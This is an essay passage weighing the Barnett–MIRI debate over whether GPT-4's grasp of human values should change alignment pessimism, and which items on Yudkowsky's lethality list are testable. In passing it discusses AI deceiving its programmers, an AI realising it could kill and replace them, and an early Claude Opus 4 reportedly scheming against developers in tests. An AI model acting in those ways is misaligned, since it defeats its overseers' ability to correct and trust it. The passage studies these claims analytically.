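Barnett accepts that MIRI always expected a superintelligence to understand human values and always thought it would be hard to make one care about them. He claims that MIRI also expected it to be hard to state those values in a usable form. In a well-known essay by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for his mother to be out of a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way he never intended because he left out nearly everything else he cared about. Soares warned in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy. In a 2017 talk, he described the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room,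 and he called this a fairly realistic picture of AI.

Unlike the broom, GPT-4 usually does what people mean, and it gives sensible answers to moral questions. Barnett concluded that AI was on its way to judging outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and openly enough for developers to use its judgments. He thought MIRI's writers should therefore become somewhat more optimistic, though he did not claim GPT-4 cares about human welfare.

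Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He had stressed the complexity of wishes because it makes the right goal harder to get into an AI's preferences. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would be part of any working machine but give no reason to expect that anyone will build one. Barnett replied that he hadn't made the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting, and had said explicitly that MIRI expected superintelligences to understand people.

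Soares also thought that most of the problem was pointing a powerful AI at any chosen goal at all. On the rest of the problem, he said it isn't enough for an AI to answer everyday moral questions as well as a person does. Developers need a goal that stays good when a superintelligence pursues it with all its ability, and he doesn't think ordinary people can state one directly either.

Bensinger conceded the most. He wrote that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that AI would use language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match humans at science, and that this changed some of their models of AI. In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he argued that AI's skill with language shouldn't make anyone much more hopeful about alignment unless somebody could explain how to use it. When a critic suggested making AIs reason in plain text so that people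 could read their thoughts, Bensinger asked whether this, even combined with several similar ideas, would solve a major part of the problem. He also wrote that MIRI should have been more explicit about the importance of inner alignment, which means getting an AI to adopt the goal its developers intended.

In 2010 a LessWrong commenter wrote that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky praised the line. Barnett later cited it as some support for the idea that Yudkowsky expected AIs to understand language only just before they became superintelligent. Bensinger said it was fine to call this a falsified prediction, but that it wasn't about alignment. Another participant said events had not falsified it, because the original comment allowed a few decades between understanding language and controlling Earth's destiny. All three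 readings are possible, because nobody had specified how long a gap "modestly" implied.

Barnett is right that MIRI's writers described stating human values as a difficulty in its own right. MIRI's writers are right that they also described the difficulty of making an AI care about those values, and a passage Barnett quotes from MIRI's research agenda distinguishes the two. The texts can't establish how much of MIRI's pessimism depended on each difficulty. To establish that, someone would have had to write a statement in 2016 like the invented one below, giving, for each premise, the probability of ruin if it turned out false.

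| Premise | Bearing of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| No AI will judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person until it can match human scientists | Refuted, or nearly so |
| Such judgments won't be good enough for a superintelligence to pursue safely | Hardly tested |
| Training won't make a very powerful AI act on such judgments once people can no longer correct it | Hardly tested |

If MIRI had published the first premise and said that its failure would lower the probability of ruin from 90% to 70%, MIRI's writers would have had to revise their estimate after GPT-4. If they had said that its failure would make no difference, Barnett would have had no case. A list of premises alone was not enough. MIRI's 2013 list included the complexity of human values as one of its five theses, and Barnett cites it, but MIRI attached no date to the thesis and named no observation that would count against it.

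Barnett asked Soares to name a moral or value-related ability that humans have and that AIs would still lack by, say, 2028. Soares doubted that the request made sense, given the nature of their disagreement, but he offered an answer. If developers trained an upcoming model only on text from before 1990 and asked it what a superintelligent machine should do, he didn't expect it to invent the sort of indirect answer that alignment researchers have since proposed, such as having the machine work out what people would want on reflection. The prediction is definite, but he said that it tests the relevant ability "only tangentially", so a critic could learn little about his pessimism from either result.

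Another participant, Vojta Kovarik, who shared MIRI's reading of the old arguments, named a more useful test. He said he would change his view if developers could make language models that users can't jailbreak, without adding separate filters to block bad inputs and outputs. Developers could succeed or fail at this long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

A year later Barnett wrote that he had been careless with his language and that many readers had misunderstood him in a predictable way. He restated his claim in terms of behaviour, saying that people on LessWrong around 2015 commonly imagined an AI that would follow a subtly flawed goal to its literal extreme, and that today's language models mostly don't do this. This version is easier to check, but it is about a community's expectations and no longer about a premise that MIRI's writers had endorsed.

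### Items on the list that forbid something

Some items on the lethality list could be used as predictions now. In item 7, Yudkowsky says nobody has found a "pivotal weak use" of AI because none exists. He means a pivotal act (one that stops everyone else from building a deadly AGI) that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out. One good example would refute the item, and a critic could describe one without building anything.

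The two sides would first have to agree on what counts as an example. Suppose a critic proposed using today's AI systems to help inspectors enforce a worldwide limit on AI chips. Yudkowsky could say that governments would be doing the decisive work and could do it without waiting for AI. So the item needs a rule about how much of the work the AI must do. With such a rule, repeated failures by serious people to find an example would also be modest evidence for the item.

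Other items are worded too cautiously to rule anything out. In item 12, Yudkowsky says that problems which appear at high intelligence "may" not show up at lower levels, or "may" return after a first patch. Item 15, about a sharp jump in ability, has the same weakness. Steady progress would count against the jump, but nothing short of superintelligence could count against the claim that the jump "may" disrupt alignment in many ways at once. If Yudkowsky replaced "may" with "usually will", researchers could test the claims by recording how often a fault trained out of one model came back in the next, and how many safety methods stopped working after each large gain in ability.

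Yudkowsky comes closest to giving a number in item 13, where he says that many alignment problems of superintelligence won't naturally appear while systems are still safe. His example is an AI that changes its outward behaviour to look more aligned and deceive its programmers. He says that if we know nothing else, we might guess that this problem is about the median in order of appearance, in which case about half of the problems would first appear after it.

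Researchers can test that guess roughly. If they had catalogued 12 kinds of misbehaviour by the time models first deceived their developers in this way, the guess implies about 12 more kinds in later models. If several much more capable generations added only one or two, the guess would look wrong, and developers would have better reason to think that they had already met most of the problems they needed to solve. If new kinds kept appearing, critics who expect lessons from weak systems to carry over would have to become less confident. In item 14, Yudkowsky adds that some problems, such as an AI realising that it could kill and replace its programmers, may appear only at fully dangerous levels of capability, and no study of safe systems can count against that claim.

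Safety researchers have begun to check their predictions against results. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* goes through several ways in which AIs might become misaligned and compares them with what has happened. One was that training a model purely to predict text would produce an agent with goals of its own. The writer had put this at 5–10%, and lowered it to 1–5% after such models grew much larger and remained predictors. Critics can hold the writer to these estimates. Misaligned personas, or bad characters that a model adopts, have been the main problem of this type in practice so far. The writer still thinks alignment is hard, mostly for reasons that haven't yet been tested.

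Item 13 also limits how pessimists can use the misbehaviour of present systems as evidence. When an early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed against its developers in tests, this gave some support to Yudkowsky's claim that goal-directed AIs will resist control. But people also saw a form of scheming while the system was still weak enough to study, which is less likely if most such problems appear only at dangerous levels of capability. Yudkowsky could reply that item 13 is about problems that appear naturally, not in contrived tests, but then the incident is also weaker evidence that AIs will resist control.
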